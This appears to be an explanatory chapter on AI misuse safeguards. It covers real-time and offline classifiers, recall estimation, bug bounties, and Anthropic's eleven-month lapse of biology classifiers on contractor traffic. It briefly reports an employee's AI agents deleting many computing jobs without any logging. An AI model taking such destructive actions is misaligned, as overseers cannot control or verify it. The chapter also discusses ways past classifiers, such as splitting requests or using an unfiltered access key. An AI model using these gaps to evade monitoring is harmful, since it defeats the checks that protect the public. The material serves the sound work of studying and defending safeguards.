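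Holding outputs back is practical only when users don't need one answer before asking for the next. An agent breaking into a network has to see the result of each command before it chooses another. If each output were held for an hour, an intrusion of 1,000 steps would take about six weeks. A batch interface is more useful to someone misusing a model in bulk, for example to write thousands of advertisements or fake news articles, and even a late ban can prevent much of that harm.

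## How do AI companies combine the two, and what happens when one fails?

Flow checks and audits miss different kinds of misuse, so large AI companies use several kinds of check. Google runs probes on Gemini's traffic, Microsoft searches its classifiers' results for repeated abuse by the same customer, and OpenAI bans clusters of accounts that its investigators find afterwards. In 2025 OpenAI described a two-stage check for biology in ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. A fast classifier picks out exchanges about biology, and a slower reasoning model determines whether the user may see the response.

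Anthropic has published more about how it combines its checks, and about a failure in which one check was off for eleven months. No rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

### Anthropic's layers

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) and *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describe these safeguards.

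| Layer | What it does | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time classifiers | Block harmful exchanges | While the model is writing |
| Offline classifiers | Search stored exchanges for harm that the first layer let through | After release |
| Bug bounty | Pays outsiders who report ways past the real-time classifiers | When someone reports one |
| Threat intelligence | Watches public forums and black markets for such methods and for stolen access keys | When one turns up |
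| Rapid response | Adjusts the classifiers to close a gap | Often within 1 to 10 days |

Anthropic's real-time classifiers, called Constitutional Classifiers, at first covered only biological weapons. The offline classifiers can be more powerful because no customer is waiting for their results, but they can't stop the exchanges they check. Anthropic uses the offline classifiers to measure how often the real-time ones miss harmful exchanges and how often they block honest users.

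The arrangement relies on Anthropic's expectation that a would-be weapon maker without expert knowledge would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If so, a gap that is closed in ten days may allow only limited damage. The company concedes that its protection is weaker when someone needs only a little guidance.

The bug bounty follows from the same assumption. Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a single method that gets past the classifiers on most questions about these weapons. In an earlier public challenge, 339 people got past a test version of the classifiers on the first of eight questions, but only four did so on all eight, each taking an estimated 33 hours or more. The deployed classifiers were smaller than the ones in the challenge and had a lower target for false alarms, so they may have been easier to beat.

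Not every model has all of these layers. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* lists the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 under a lower level of protection, which includes training the model to avoid harmful answers and giving outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities. Protections can also differ between versions of the same model. Anthropic's system card describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as one model, with extra blocking in biology and cybersecurity on Fable 5, the version for general use.

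### Using one layer to measure another

An offline monitor can help measure how much the real-time classifier misses, which can't be determined from flags alone. Suppose the monitor reads a whole day's traffic, including the exchanges that the classifier blocked. The classifier has flagged 90 exchanges that reviewers confirm as harmful. The monitor finds 80 harmful exchanges, 72 of which are among those 90.

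The classifier caught 72 of the 80 harmful exchanges that the monitor found, so its recall is about 90%. It caught 90 harmful exchanges in all, so the day's total is about 90 / 0.9 = 100. Together, the two checks found 98 different exchanges, which leaves about two that both missed.

This works only if the two checks miss different things. Suppose both also overlook another 50 harmful exchanges, perhaps because the rules behind both leave out a kind of harm. The counts would not change, so the company would still calculate a recall of 90%, although the true figure would be 60%.

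The bug bounty is a better test for one kind of misuse. Anthropic planned to run its offline classifiers on the participants' traffic. It already knows these people are trying to get past the safeguards, so it can count how many of them the classifiers identify. But paid testers may behave differently from someone who is trying to make a weapon and has no reason to report success.

An offline monitor may also read only part of the traffic. The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's monitoring of AI use by its own staff, which looks mainly for misbehaviour by the models. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, puts coverage at all of the traffic in some categories and 0.2% or less in others. Staff read about 50 cases a week by hand. If a company audited a random 0.2% of customer traffic, it would have a 94% chance of reading at least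 one of the 1,440 harmful requests in the earlier 48-hour example. But it would read only about three of them on average, too few to reveal a pattern that no single request contains.

The staff monitors are also a cascade. According to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discards most of the correct alarms.

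### From an audit to a classifier

Misuse that an audit finds can become training data for the real-time classifiers. In a safety policy clause copied in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, Anthropic commits to regularly updating its classifiers with data from its offline monitoring, bug bounty and other tests. Anthropic also says it used what it learned from every operation in its September 2026 misuse report to strengthen its safeguards.

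Anthropic first decides how urgently to respond to an attack by considering how widely known the method is, how many questions it works on, how good the resulting answers are, what a fix would cost and how much the fix would disturb honest users. A few observed attacks are not enough to train a classifier well, so a language model writes many similar ones, and Anthropic trains a classifier on them. In its research, this greatly reduced the success of attacks like the ones observed, but had a smaller effect on different attacks. If an attack exposes a basic weakness in the system, the company expects to need weeks or months to build a new defence.

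How well a ten-day fix works depends on how quickly someone can misuse the model before the fix is in place. Suppose an audit finds the method after one day and retraining takes another ten. The company can ban the first account at once, but anyone else who knows the method has 11 days to use it. At the three useful answers a day that Clymer and colleagues assumed for a novice, that person would get 33 answers. Anthropic's estimate for a weapons project is "dozens of queries", so ten days may be only just fast enough. If retraining took one day, the person would get six answers.

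Some findings can't be turned into a flow check. For example, a classifier trained on the fake dating personas' messages would probably also flag ordinary role-play, so the company has to keep looking for that kind of operation in account records.

If the loop trains the real-time classifier mainly on what the offline monitor finds, the classifier will tend to miss what the monitor misses, and comparing the two will overstate recall. Reports from paid outsiders help because they do not depend on either classifier. In thezvi's reading of the August 2026 risk report, the UK AI Security Institute was much better at finding new ways past the classifiers than Anthropic's other sources.

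### Eleven months without the biology classifiers

AI companies pay contractors to talk to their models and rate the answers, and use the results in training. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms these contractors used. Anthropic disclosed the failure in its August 2026 *Risk Report*, and The Next Web gives the fullest account of it.

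About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models, as ordinary customers can. Outside vendors had hired and vetted them, but many vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the less capable weapon makers Anthropic worries about. The company writes that such a person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors before April 2026.

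The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging of the classifiers' verdicts. If it had turned off only the blocking, harmful exchanges would have gone through, but reviewers would have had a list of them. Anthropic's plans for trusted customers work that way. After vetting these customers, the company exempts them from some real-time blocking but continues to monitor their use, and it can turn the blocking back on.

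Anthropic still had the transcripts, so after discovering the failure it had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written in that period for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk.

| Source of the transcript | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same systems | 757 | None reported |
| Red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave in order to find its weaknesses | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
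| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read. A few conversations covered biology that could serve either harmful or harmless purposes. Anthropic concluded that the failure was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

The company also corrected its February risk assessment, which had rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It now says the rating should have been "low", because the assessment had not considered the contractors' platforms.

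### What the scan could have missed

The scan is good evidence against widespread misuse. If the model recognises a share *r* of harmful transcripts and there are *m* of them, the chance that it misses them all is

(1 − *r*)ᵐ,

provided that each miss is independent of the others. With a recall of 80%, the chance is 20% for a single harmful transcript, 0.8% for three and about one in ten million for ten. These chances are too low if one person wrote all ten transcripts in a style that the model fails to recognise. The true recall is also unknown, and a second model from another company, or a set of planted examples, would have helped to estimate it.

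The scan covered what people wrote to the model. If Sonnet 5 did not also see the responses, it could have missed exchanges where a vague question got a dangerous answer. Flagging transcripts one at a time could also miss tasks split across several transcripts.

The red-teaming transcripts are the hardest to interpret. Red-teamers ask for dangerous information as part of their job, and Anthropic says a malicious person could have obtained a red-teaming role, so malicious and legitimate requests may look the same. Staff read 30 of the 378 transcripts and found nothing clearly concerning, but at 95% confidence that result is consistent with as many as about 34 concerning transcripts in the whole group. Reading the other 348 at five minutes each would take 29 hours.

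Anthropic's point about short conversations has some merit, because a weapons project would normally need many answers. But the contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each over the eleven months, so someone could have received a lot of guidance in small pieces across many short conversations. thezvi also doubts that harm requires sustained use, since a person may be stuck on just one step that one good answer might solve. Anthropic admits some uncertainty about this in its 2025 safeguards report, which suggests that a novice might get a useful plan quickly and then carry it out without the model.

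### Noticing that a check has stopped

If a check raises no flags, there may be no misuse, or the check may not be running. A company can tell which if a separate system, such as the one that bills customers or runs the servers, counts the exchanges. The contractors produced about 400,000 exchanges a day. At the 0.05% rate that Anthropic later measured on ordinary traffic, its classifiers would have flagged about 200 of them daily.

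Even at a fiftieth of that rate, the company should have expected four flags a day. The chance of seeing none would be about 2% for a single day and less than one in a trillion for a whole week. An alarm for missing flags could have revealed the problem within days. A company can also send a known harmful test request through every route to its models each day and check that a flag appears in the log. Both methods require a complete list of the routes, and Anthropic's February assessment had left this route out.

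Such alarms matter because people often discover these failures by accident. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to contractors who had obtained an access key through a flaw in a data-collection platform. For about two weeks, they could use Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biology classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, made a similar complaint in a letter to the company about the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, one of which went unnoticed for about three months.

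Anthropic writes that discovering the contractor failure makes it more likely that similar problems exist, and thezvi is troubled by how long such mistakes last and how much traffic they affect.

Stored records let a company find out afterwards what happened. In another incident from the August report, an Anthropic employee's AI agents deleted a large number of computing jobs, and nobody had logged the agents' activity. The company believes the deletion was a mistake but, as rud.is points out, it has no record to confirm this.

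### How long should a company keep the text?

The scan of the contractors' exchanges needed transcripts up to eleven months old. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after 30 days, only about 12 million of the 133 million exchanges would have been left to search, assuming the traffic was spread evenly.

Anthropic is moving towards keeping customers' text for 30 days on its most capable models. rud.is cites two reasons from the August report: cyberattacks and weapons projects may be split into separate tasks, and a thief may take over a customer's account or access key and use it to attack that customer's systems, data or employees. Anthropic says it has seen attacks of the second kind and caught several only by looking across many requests over time, so retention protects some customers.

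A 30-day window may still be too short to catch a slow project. Suppose someone makes 60 requests over 90 days, and each one shifts a monitor's score by 0.36 standard deviations, as estimated earlier for split biology questions. A test on all 60 scores, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, would catch the project 38% of the time. A 30-day window would contain only about 20 of the requests, and the same test on those would catch the project 7% of the time.

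### Customers who were promised zero retention

Under a zero-retention agreement, an AI company does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them. Hospitals, banks and law firms may want such terms because their requests can contain medical records, account details or legal advice. A real-time classifier can still check each exchange, but if it fails, as it did with the contractors, the company has no stored text to scan later.

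These customers have good reasons to object to longer storage. Thieves can steal stored text, employees can read it out of curiosity, and courts can demand it. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in copyright lawsuits. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers with zero-retention agreements.

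Under its change, Anthropic would ask such customers to give up a protection so that it can detect misuse that mostly has nothing to do with them. rud.is expects some heavily regulated customers to leave. Limiting the change to the most capable models reduces the conflict, since a hospital could use a weaker model for patient records, but it would then lose the better model for work where accuracy may matter a great deal.

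The law restricts what data a company can store and for how long, although it seldom sets an exact number of days. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to have a lawful basis for holding personal data and to keep it no longer than its purpose requires. Preventing fraud can count as a legitimate interest, but the company must weigh that interest against the rights of the people concerned. It would have to explain why it needs 30 days rather than seven. When a hospital sends patient records to a model, the AI company usually acts as a processor, which may handle the data only on the hospital's instructions. Searching those records for its own purposes could go beyond that role, so changing the storage period may also mean changing the contract.

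A company could store only the exchanges that its flow check flagged, which would be about 5,000 of the 10 million in the earlier example. That would protect nearly everyone's privacy, but it would discard the harmless-looking requests that make up a split task. In the contractor failure, the company would have kept nothing, because the system recorded no flags.

A running total doesn't require stored text either, and the company could keep updating it for years. It might catch the 90-day project that a 30-day window misses. But reviewers would have only a suspicious number, with no way to tell a weapons project from a biology student's coursework. If the contract allowed it, they could then start storing the account's text and judge the account by its later activity.

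Customers could also keep the records themselves and search them when the AI company reports something odd. This suits a hospital whose key has been stolen, because the hospital wants to find the thief and already has the right to hold its patients' records. It does not help when the customer is the one misusing the model.
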